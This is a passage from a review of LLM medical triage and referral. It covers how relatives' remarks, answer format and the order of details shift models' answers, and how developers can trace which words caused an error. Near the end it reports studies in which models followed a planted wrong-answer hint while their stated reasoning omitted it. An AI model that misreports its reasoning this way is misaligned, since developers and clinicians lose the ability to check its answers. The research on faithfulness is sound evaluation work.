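This result is more relevant to specialty referral than the experiments on self-care and visits. A patient with early lupus may have vague pains and tiredness for months. If a model puts these down to anxiety, it could suggest a psychiatrist, or nobody, when the patient needs a rheumatologist. But Omar's team measured the explanation and the urgency, and an explanation does not always decide the referral. Anxiety can cause physical symptoms, so a careful doctor might give the word a little weight, but nearly tripling the rate of psychological explanations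 is harder to defend when the clinical findings have not changed.

A dismissive comment in the referring doctor's note also reduced the models' agreement with the specialists, mainly because the models rated the case as less urgent.

Omar and colleagues detected no effect from race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status or a language barrier, although they had expected the patient's social background to distort the answers most. This is encouraging, but the study covered only one specialty and used notes written in a clinician's style. A note that mentions a language barrier doesn't reproduce the spelling or phrasing of patients who struggle with the language.

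### A relative who thinks it is nothing

Patients often pass on what their families think. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested the effect of such remarks on ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. The underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini, according to the study log.

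The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with and without objective data such as blood results, which made 60 cases. Every case had four possible levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians assigned the correct level using published guidelines. In half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

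ChatGPT Health then answered 16 versions of each case, giving 960 answers in total. The versions combined two races, two genders, an obstacle to getting care (present or absent) and a remark that family or friends had played down the symptoms (present or absent). The paper calls the effect of such a remark "anchoring", using the word to mean more than holding on to a first impression.

In borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable, the answer shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark (32 of 240) and 3.3% without it (8 of 240). But only 21 of those 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the remark seems to have made the answers less consistent more than it made them less urgent. Nearly all the answers stayed within the acceptable range, and only 3 of the 480 fell below it.

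In cases where the only correct triage level was "within 24 to 48 hours" or more urgent, the remark did no visible harm. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.9% of these cases without the remark and 13.4% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect either, although the estimate for race was too imprecise to rule out a serious effect.

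This is to be expected if other people's opinions mostly affect borderline cases, as Hong and colleagues found distractors do in exam questions. A relative's reassurance is unlikely to change a model's advice about an obvious stroke. The danger is greater when it is unclear whether a patient needs care now or can wait until tomorrow. False medical claims, such as those in MedMisBench, are a different problem.

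One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that citing 960 answers makes the test sound larger than it was, because most of the variations hardly affected the advice.

### What the answer format adds

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, a result that drew the most attention but had little to do with relatives. The figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British publication for GPs.

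Unlike a normal chat, the prompt required the model to choose one letter from A to D, to rely only on the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much of the under-triage came from this format. They ran the same 60 cases, without the added remarks, through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each case appeared in its original structured wording and in a patient's voice, and the models answered with a letter or in free text. Two LLMs then converted each free-text answer into a letter. The last column covers the four versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

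| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Structured | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

When the models answered with a letter, they were slightly more accurate with the patient's wording than with the structured wording. This is some of the most recent evidence on wording, and it suggests that models from 2026 can handle ordinary patient language when the facts are complete. It doesn't cover fear or exaggeration, since the rewrites aimed to keep the urgency the same.

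The 50% in the bottom row is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers told the patient to see a doctor soon. In the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all cases, about 60% of free-text answers depended in this way on something the patient still had to check or report.

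An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. On the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs in both formats. So a multiple-choice format can cause or remove under-triage, depending on the case. The team first argued that the failures came from the format rather than the models' ability. They have since narrowed that claim because the models generated a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring.

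These results don't disprove the original finding either, because the models were different and the 51.6% pools 16 versions of each emergency. On the plain version alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four emergency cases, and four cases are too few for a useful comparison.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three small open models for the source of the format effect. When the cases were written in a patient's voice, Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% answering with letters and 71.7% in free text. The larger Gemma 3 12B did better with letters, scoring 81.7% compared with 71.7% in free text. Qwen3 8B also did better with letters, but the difference could be due to chance.

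To test whether the format changed how the models processed the case, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect emergencies from the models' internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.95 in every model while the model was processing the patient's description, whichever format followed. This suggests that the format matters later, when the model turns the case into an answer. This isn't proof, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

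A simpler experiment supports the same view for the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers kept the patient details and the four options the same but attached the options to different letters, the model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost as high as in free text.

A tester who compares a calm message with a frightened one should keep the answer format identical, including which letter stands for which level. If the deployed system writes free text, a clinician should read a sample of the answers that changed, because different scorers could put "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" in different categories.

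## How the order of details changes the answer

Patients often don't begin with what matters most. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, note that a patient may start with the problem that is easiest to describe and mention another only when asked. They cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient's and physician's descriptions of the chief complaint disagreed in 32.6% of cases. In their hypothetical example, a patient reports a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. The breathlessness is more urgent, because a rash with sudden trouble breathing can mean a severe allergic reaction.

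### Moving the same sentence

A detail's position can affect a model's answer even when its content stays the same. The simple classifier in the earlier rash example adds up a weight for each word, so it gives the same answer regardless of word order. In most LLMs, however, a word's representation can draw only on the words before it. The representation of "chest" therefore depends on whether "rash" has already appeared, and the answer may change with the order.

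To test position, a tester keeps every sentence and moves one of them:

| Position of the distractor | Patient's words |
|---|---|
| Last | "An itchy rash has spread across my chest. I have no fever. My father had heart surgery." |
| Middle | "An itchy rash has spread across my chest. My father had heart surgery. I have no fever." |
| First | "My father had heart surgery. An itchy rash has spread across my chest. I have no fever." |

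All three patients belong in dermatology. If a model repeatedly chooses cardiology for only one version, the position of the sentence caused that choice. Each sentence has to mean the same thing in every position. "It started on Monday" would not, because after the sentence about the father it could refer to his surgery.

### Reordered medical notes

The early evidence on order comes from obsolete models. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, asked three models from the Llama 2 generation to diagnose patients who had one of four abdominal diseases. The patient's history always came first, and the researchers tried every order of the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. One model's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points depending on the order. The largest ranges for the other two models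 were 7.9 and 5.4 points. The best order differed between diseases, so a hospital could not have solved the problem by standardising the order.

The order of information may also affect doctors' judgments. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of inconsistency in those judgments, names order as a possible cause, because people tend to remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle.

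In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) tested newer models on the records of children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. They used an LLM to turn each record into a short narrative, then swapped the narrative's two halves.

| Model | Regensburg, original | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, original | Düsseldorf, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
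| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 79.7% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 51.5% | 72.4% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 58.4% | 70.4% | 76.1% |

The same swap lowered accuracy in Regensburg and raised it in Düsseldorf. The counts suggest that this difference came from how common appendicitis was at each hospital. After the swap, all three models diagnosed appendicitis more often at both hospitals. Most of the extra diagnoses were wrong in Regensburg, where only 43% of the children had appendicitis, and right in Düsseldorf, where 76% did. A tester who looked only at accuracy in Düsseldorf would have concluded that the swap improved the models, when it had mainly made them more likely to diagnose appendicitis.

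### Rating urgency during a conversation

In those experiments the model received all the information at once, but a nurse in a real triage conversation hears the details gradually and may have to judge the urgency before hearing them all.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six LLMs. They used LLM-based simulators to turn 425 emergency department records, spread almost evenly over the five ESI levels, into conversations between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Each model received the ESI rules and rated the patient's urgency at five points: after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. The models also rated the 425 written records.

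The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its size, so rating a level 1 patient as level 5 counts 16 times as much as rating them level 2.

| Model | Complete record | Opening of the conversation | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
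| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

No model improved significantly between the opening and the end of the simulated conversations, and the two Qwen models became significantly worse. Agreement was higher on the clinician-written conversations, at 0.48 to 0.63 by the end, but it did not improve significantly with more turns either. The margins of error are wide because there were so few conversations.

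A flat score isn't necessarily a fault, because the later turns might add little. The first two ESI questions ask whether the patient needs life-saving treatment or is at high risk, and the chief complaint and first vital signs are often enough to answer both. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an exploratory result on diagnosis that fits this explanation. Adding vital signs and previous history to a patient's sex and chief complaint raised LLMs' accuracy by only 0.2 points.

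Clinicians did far better than the models on the same conversations. Srirag and colleagues gave 50 of the simulated conversations to two doctors and a nurse, who, like the models, could commit to a triage level at each checkpoint or wait for more information. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The lowest of these scores came from a doctor with three months' experience in an emergency department, and it was still three times that of the best model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215.

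The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models before committing to a rating. Most models usually committed a quarter or half of the way through the remaining turns. Waiting longer would probably not have closed the gap, because when the models had to give a rating at every checkpoint, their final ratings were no better than their earlier ones. Part of the clinicians' lead may come from judging the opening better, which cannot be ruled out because they did not have to rate every conversation from its opening alone.

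### Removing and moving the opening

Srirag and colleagues altered the simulated conversations to find out which turns the ratings depended on. The table shows the range of changes in agreement across the six models.

| Change to the conversation | Effect at the first checkpoint | Effect after the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening four turns removed | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Opening four turns moved to the end | Same as removing them | −0.03 to +0.01 |
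| Turns shuffled | −0.25 to −0.09 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Turns between the opening and halfway point removed | None expected | −0.02 to +0.01 |

Removing, delaying or shuffling the opening lowered agreement early in the conversation, while removing later turns barely changed the final rating. The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning that the complaint largely determines the rating and later information hardly improves it.

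In the last column, where models had the whole conversation, moving the complaint to the end or shuffling the turns had no detectable effect on agreement for any of the six models. Removing the opening still had a detectable effect for only three, Gemma 4 E4B and the two Qwen models. The ratings therefore seem to depend more on what the complaint is than on where it appears. Removing the opening may not remove all information about the complaint, since models asked to reconstruct it from the remaining turns often came close.

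The researchers report the change in overall agreement but not how many patients received a different rating, so some individual ratings may still have changed in opposite directions.

### Why later evidence did not help

The models could identify important information in the later turns. Srirag and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list red flags, or warning signs of serious illness, in everything after the opening. The two models agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients in the simulated conversations, and 5.0 and 0.8 in the clinician-written ones. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that the red flags were correct, but sicker patients should have more of them.

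Yet the correct level became less probable as the conversation went on. For the four models with downloadable weights, the researchers calculated surprisal, which is

**−ln P(correct level | conversation so far)**

Average surprisal, which is higher when a model gives the correct level less probability, rose in all four models on the simulated conversations. For Qwen 3.5 9B it rose from 2.22 to 2.96, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 11% to 5%. On the clinician-written conversations it rose in three models and fell in Gemma 4 E4B.

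Srirag and colleagues take this to mean that the models extract the evidence but fail to combine it into a rating. However, average surprisal would also rise if a model grew more confident without becoming more accurate, because confident mistakes have a large effect on the average. That would still be a problem in triage, but it would not mean that each new fact pushed the model further from the right answer.

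The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3 and under-triaged level 1 patients at every checkpoint. They also agreed with one another much more than with the correct levels, so a majority vote among them would repeat many of their errors.

The main runs had extended reasoning switched off. Turning it on did not help. With it on, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.355 after the opening to 0.289 at the end. Asking the models to plan before answering, or taking the most common of five answers, did not make scores improve steadily during the conversation either.

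The study's main weakness is that it relies on simulated conversations, which may be harder for models than real ones. Every model scored higher at the end of the clinician-written conversations than at the end of the simulated ones. But the three clinicians had little difficulty with the simulated conversations, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### Answering before the evidence is complete

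Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested what happens when a model's first answer is final. They showed nine models 1,050 published cases, one finding at a time, and after each finding the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. They then reordered the findings that came before there was enough evidence to settle the diagnosis. This changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes, depending on the model.

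Feng and colleagues' count includes both changes of diagnosis and cases where a model answered in one order but never answered in the other. When a model reached the decisive finding in both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses similar probabilities. Order therefore had more effect on whether and when the model answered than on the probabilities it gave. Extended reasoning made early answers more common, and seven models using it answered too soon in 94% to nearly 100% of cases.

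A striking detail can also prompt an early answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the same laboratory results to different points in ten-turn exam cases and told GPT-5 mini to wait until it had enough information. The model answered immediately in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2, compared with 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

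The same study contains the best evidence that a model can correct its first impression. When GPT-5 mini could revise its answer, 76.5% of its first answers on MedQA cases were right, compared with 94.8% of its final answers. It scored 95.5% when it received each case all at once, so revising recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by answering early. Correction was probably easier than it would be in triage, because exam cases contain decisive clues by design and the model had a list of possible answers from the start. In systems that ask their own questions, the opening details can also influence which evidence they collect, as *CLIMB* (2026) found with four open models.

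### When the patient begins with a distractor

Srirag and colleagues' models seemed to rely heavily on the opening complaint when rating urgency. A referral model that did the same would be less affected by irrelevant details that come later, but it would miss a decisive symptom mentioned late and could be misled by an incidental opening detail. This is an inference, because the study did not test irrelevant openings or the choice of specialty.

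| Patient's words | Right response | Expected response from such a model |
|---|---|---|
| "I have an itchy rash on my chest. My father had heart surgery." | Dermatology | Dermatology |
| "I have an itchy rash on my chest. Since this morning I've been struggling to breathe." | Emergency care | Dermatology, without urgency |
| "My father had heart surgery. I have an itchy rash on my chest." | Dermatology | Possibly cardiology |

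The error in the last row is the least certain. A model that has the whole message may recognise the rash as the complaint even though the father's surgery comes first, just as moving the complaint made little difference in the complete conversations. The risk is greater if the system suggests a department before the patient has finished.

A hospital also can't rely on the correct answer in the first row. Hong and colleagues found that distractors were most harmful at the end of exam questions. Feng and colleagues found that strong misleading findings made a wrong diagnosis seem more likely even after the model had received enough information to establish the correct one. Both teams designed their additions to support a particular wrong answer, so a passing remark about a father's surgery should have less effect. Nobody has measured how much the position of such a remark matters in specialty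 referral.

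## Finding which words decided an answer

A paired test starts with a known distractor, but after a failure, a developer has to find out which words caused it. Suppose a patient wrote, "An itchy rash has spread across my chest. My father had heart surgery," and the model chose cardiology. The developer can look at the model's attention weights, edit the message, read the model's stated reasoning or examine its internal numbers. Only editing the message directly shows whether a word changed the answer.

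### Attention heat maps

A transformer already computes attention weights for every message, so they are the easiest evidence to get for anyone who runs the model on their own computers. A heat map colours each word by its weight.

In *Deep Attention Model for Triage of Emergency Department Patients* (2018), Gligorijevic, Stojanovic and colleagues used records of 338,500 emergency visits to build a model that predicted how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, a patient would need. In their heat maps of sample triage notes written by nurses, "gunshot" and "chest pain" stood out, while "pt", short for patient, did not. They wanted triage staff to read the highlighted words as the basis for the prediction, which would help staff catch the model's errors.

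The word that stands out most on an attention map may not be the one that most affected the answer, because an attention weight doesn't show what a word's representation contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the patient with the rash, "chest" has a weight of 0.6 and its representation favours cardiology by 0.1, while "surgery" has a weight of 0.1 and its representation favours cardiology by 3. "Chest" then adds 0.06 to the cardiology score and "surgery" adds 0.30, although "chest" has six times the weight.

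Earlier layers may also have added information from "itchy" and "rash" to the representation of "chest". A high weight on "chest" could then be part of the reason a model chooses dermatology.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in LSTM networks, which predate transformers. They ranked each text's words twice, once by attention weight and once by the effect of deleting them, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the task.

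They also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For a negative film review, the network had put most weight on "waste", but moving the weight to "was" gave the same score. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When a summary indicated diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

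Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with the effects of deleting words, but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights that produce the same result. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights without retraining the network, even though the parts that compute the weights are trained together with the rest of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding such alternatives shows only that attention isn't the sole possible explanation.

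"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes a simple check: give every word equal weight and see whether the network gets worse. If it doesn't, a heat map of the learned weights explains little. On one news task, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On a diabetes task, it was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones.

The triage model's heat maps do poorly on a similar check. A version of the model that just added up the word representations identified patients who would need many resources with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the version with attention. Attention helped more in predicting the exact number of resources, raising accuracy from 39.6% to 43.3%.

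Later work on language models also gives reasons for caution about using attention to find which words decided an answer. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in four small models, but predictions did not improve overall in any of them. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model was told not to use a particular word. Its attention to that word was almost the same when it used the word (0.011) as when it avoided it (0.012).

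Attention can still help a developer decide what to test first. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns to use attention weights to predict the effects of deleting text. It performed about as well as a method that needs much more computation, but it misses the effects of words that act together. A paediatric triage model gave attention to words such as "home" and "reported" in cases it got wrong. This made the words worth testing, but it did not show that they had caused the errors.

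### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes a word or clause and measures how the answer changes. For a clause *c* in a message *x*, and the specialty *S* that the model chose, the effect is

**effect of c = ln P(S | x) − ln P(S | x without c)**

A positive number means the clause made the model more likely to choose *S*. Logarithms compare ratios, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts the same as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

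The table applies the formula to the simple classifier with invented weights, which wrongly chose cardiology for the rash.

| Removed from the message | P(cardiology) | Effect | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | – | Cardiology |
| "chest" | 0.13 | 1.78 | Dermatology |
| The father's surgery | 0.43 | 0.59 | Dermatology |
| "itchy" | 0.92 | −0.18 | Cardiology |
| "rash" | 0.97 | −0.23 | Cardiology |

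As before, removing either distractor corrects the referral, but "chest" has the larger effect. The negative numbers mean that "itchy" and "rash" counted against cardiology, so the model used the complaint but gave it too little weight. If removing "rash" had made no difference, the developer would have a different fault to fix.

Developers can read these probabilities directly from open models. With a service that returns only text, they can run each version many times and count the answers. If the model chooses cardiology in 18 of 20 runs with the clause and 3 of 20 without it, the estimated effect is ln(0.90 / 0.15), or 1.79. The answer format must stay the same in every run, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the format can change triage results.

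### When deletion misleads

Deleting "chest" from "An itchy rash has spread across my chest" leaves an incomplete sentence. The model's training data contained few sentences like this, and its answer may change because the sentence is broken. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful account of which words mattered. The account must predict how edits to the text change the model's answer, and the edits must be of a kind that the model's training covered.

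Removing the whole phrase "across my chest" leaves the text natural. Other deletions also leave natural text but change the facts. For example, removing "My father" from "My father had heart surgery" leaves "Had heart surgery", which sounds like the patient's own history.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the choice of edit can matter. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each text, they kept the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They then checked how often the top-ranked words preserved the prediction better than the same number of random words. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention ranking won 86.4% of these comparisons with deletion but only 42.6%, worse than chance, with replacement.

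Removing one clause changes a text much less than deleting four fifths of it, so a developer should expect less distortion. The comparison with random words is still worth copying. If removing any clause of similar length changes the probability the model assigns to cardiology by about as much as removing the suspected clause does, the test gives no evidence that the suspected clause matters more than the others.

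Deletion also fails when two details support the same answer. Suppose the patient with the rash also mentions their brother's pacemaker, which raises the cardiology total by 1.5, just as the father's surgery does.

| Removed from the longer message | P(cardiology) | Effect | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | – | Cardiology |
| The father's surgery | 0.77 | 0.20 | Cardiology |
| The brother's pacemaker | 0.77 | 0.20 | Cardiology |
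| Both relatives | 0.43 | 0.79 | Dermatology |

A developer who removed one clause at a time would conclude that neither relative mattered much, but removing clauses in pairs reveals the problem. A message with six clauses has 15 pairs, so testing every clause and every pair takes only 21 edited versions.

Hospital records are too long for a full search, but random sampling can replace it. In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) repeatedly hid random blocks of a medical record and compared a diagnosis's average probability with each block hidden and visible. Two clinicians, who did not know which method had picked each block, judged 18% and 19% of this method's top blocks informative for the diagnosis, compared with 10% and 11% for an earlier method.

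This shows that the method finds medically sensible text, which may not be the text the model used. If a sentence about a father's surgery had decided a diagnosis, a good method would pick it, and a clinician would rightly call it uninformative. Basu and Chakraborty likewise found no detectable link between how well an explanation matched the words people had marked as evidence and how well it did on their test.

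### Replacing the word

Replacing a word, as in a paired test, is often cleaner than deleting it, because the sentence stays natural. If the model switches to dermatology when "chest" is changed to "back", its original answer depended on the word "chest".

The test shows only the effect of writing "chest" instead of "back", and "back" has associations of its own, so it helps to try several locations. If the model sends a rash on the chest to cardiology but rashes on the back, arm and knee to dermatology, the fault is specific to the chest. If it also sends the rash on the knee to orthopaedics, it is probably choosing the department by body part in general.

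The same method applies to the father's surgery. Changing "heart surgery" to "knee surgery" removes the mention of the heart while still describing a relative's operation. Changing "My father" to "My neighbour" removes the family connection, which helps to show whether the model is treating the sentence as family history or reacting to the words "heart surgery".

### Removing one symptom at a time

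Ahmed used deletion on the medical model Clef-Flash in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (October 2026). Clef-Flash has 9 billion parameters and gives a probability for every disease on a fixed list without writing any text. Ahmed trained it further on 960 short symptom descriptions covering 24 diseases and tested it on another 240, where it was right 95.42% of the time. Two simple classifiers that score words and word pairs by frequency, trained on the same descriptions, each reached 98.75%.

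The result is better evidence about the test than about the large model. If counting words is enough to get nearly every case right, few of the descriptions use words that point to the wrong disease.

Ahmed then wrote four descriptions and removed one clause at a time. In the psoriasis case, removing "dry silvery scales peeling off" lowered the probability of psoriasis from above 99.99% to 0.12%, an effect of about 6.7 by the formula above. The model instead gave a probability of 99.59% to impetigo, a skin infection. Impetigo could explain the itchy, cracked and bleeding rash that remained in the description, but a clinician would hardly be so certain. Removing only "itchy red rash" made no measurable difference.

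In the arthritis case, removing the mention of painful joint swelling lowered the probability from 98.69% to 8.18%. In the asthma and malaria cases, removing any single clause changed the probability by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Ahmed attributes this to the remaining symptoms, which still supported the diagnosis.

Those tiny changes may hide larger relative ones. Removing "severe shaking chills" lowered the probability of malaria from 99.98% to 99.96%, so the combined probability of other diseases roughly doubled. When a model is nearly certain of an answer, both the answer's probability and its logarithm barely change. It then helps to track the correct specialty's probability as well. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% after removing a clause would be easy to overlook, but it shows that the clause was suppressing the right answer.

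The four purpose-written descriptions are only illustrations, and none contained a distractor. The model named diseases rather than choosing departments, but the procedure would work unchanged for a referral model.

### What the model gives as its reasons

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it in about a minute. If the reasoning uses a distractor, the developer has good reason to suspect that it affected the answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning went from granite countertops to a kidney crisis. Deleting the countertops from the patient description and running the model again would show whether they changed the diagnosis.

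If the reasoning doesn't mention the distractor, that is only weak evidence that the distractor had no effect on the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness on 100 medical exam questions by adding a line that named a wrong option as correct.

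| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

These percentages show that a model can follow a sentence in its prompt and give a medical argument without mentioning it. They don't predict how often a distractor will change an answer, because a line that states the answer is a much stronger cue than a remark about a father.

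The researchers also blanked out, one at a time, the details that the models had cited as steps in their reasoning. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The other details may not have influenced the answer, but for some of them, the rest of the question may have provided similar evidence, as with the two relatives with heart trouble.

Developers should save the model's hidden reasoning if they can, along with the explanation users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open reasoning model. The hidden reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of these cases, and the visible answer in about 33%. Training also affects how often a model mentions such influences. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of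 the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints.

A model's reasoning may not even reflect a change in the case. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details such as severity, age and sex in medical exam questions. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of these edits left the answer unchanged and the new detail unmentioned. For instance, when the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form.

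The percentage probably overstates the fault. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A model that doesn't mention a patient's new age may also have correctly treated it as unimportant. The mountain sickness example is more worrying, because the reasoning got the question wrong.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can still be faithful when it omits the hint, and gives examples in which a hint changes the argument as well as the answer. For the patient with the rash, a model might write that "symptoms in the chest need a cardiac assessment" only when the message mentions the father's surgery. That detail would then have affected the answer through an argument that never mentions it.

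To catch this, a developer can compare the reasoning with and without the distractor and look for where they diverge. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a more thorough method, which restarts the model many times from different points in its reasoning. If the share of cardiology answers rises slowly from one point to the next, the distractor has probably biased the whole argument a little at a time.

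### Features inside the model

The most demanding approach is to examine the numbers inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to convert those numbers into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts that make it active, or nonzero.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for medical features in 11 open Qwen and Gemma models. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a billing code that placed the main diagnosis in one of 17 disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best single feature for recognising a group scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

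A feature that only detected the word "heart" might also score well. To check for this, the researchers took the ten best features for each group and counted how many became active on different kinds of text. These are the results for the Qwen models:

| Text | Active features, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full discharge summaries from the group | 10 |
| Disease names alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| The title of the disease group | 1.3–2.9 |
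| Summaries from a neighbouring group | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences unrelated to medicine | 0.016 or less |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to a clinical narrative rather than to isolated terms. The low count for neighbouring groups shows that a long medical text isn't enough to activate them. But a summary about lung disease describes a different illness and also contains fewer heart words, so the features could still be responding to the number of heart words. A message from a skin patient that repeatedly mentions relatives' heart operations would be a harder test.

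The researchers also tested whether the models use this information. They combined each group's features into a direction, added it to the model's internal numbers and asked the model to choose among the 17 groups. This raised the average probability of the correct group in every model, by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by 0.1 to 1.9 in the Gemma models. For two Gemma models the gain could have been due to chance, and for a third, random directions did about as well. To rule out other explanations, they also tried directions for the wrong group, directions learned from shuffled labels, and a direct push towards the correct answer letter.

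In the Qwen models, the disease group could be read from nearly every layer, but adding the direction worked best in the second half of the network. Finding an active heart feature in a misdirected case therefore doesn't prove that the feature decided the referral. To test that, a developer would have to suppress the feature and see whether the model switched the referral back to dermatology.

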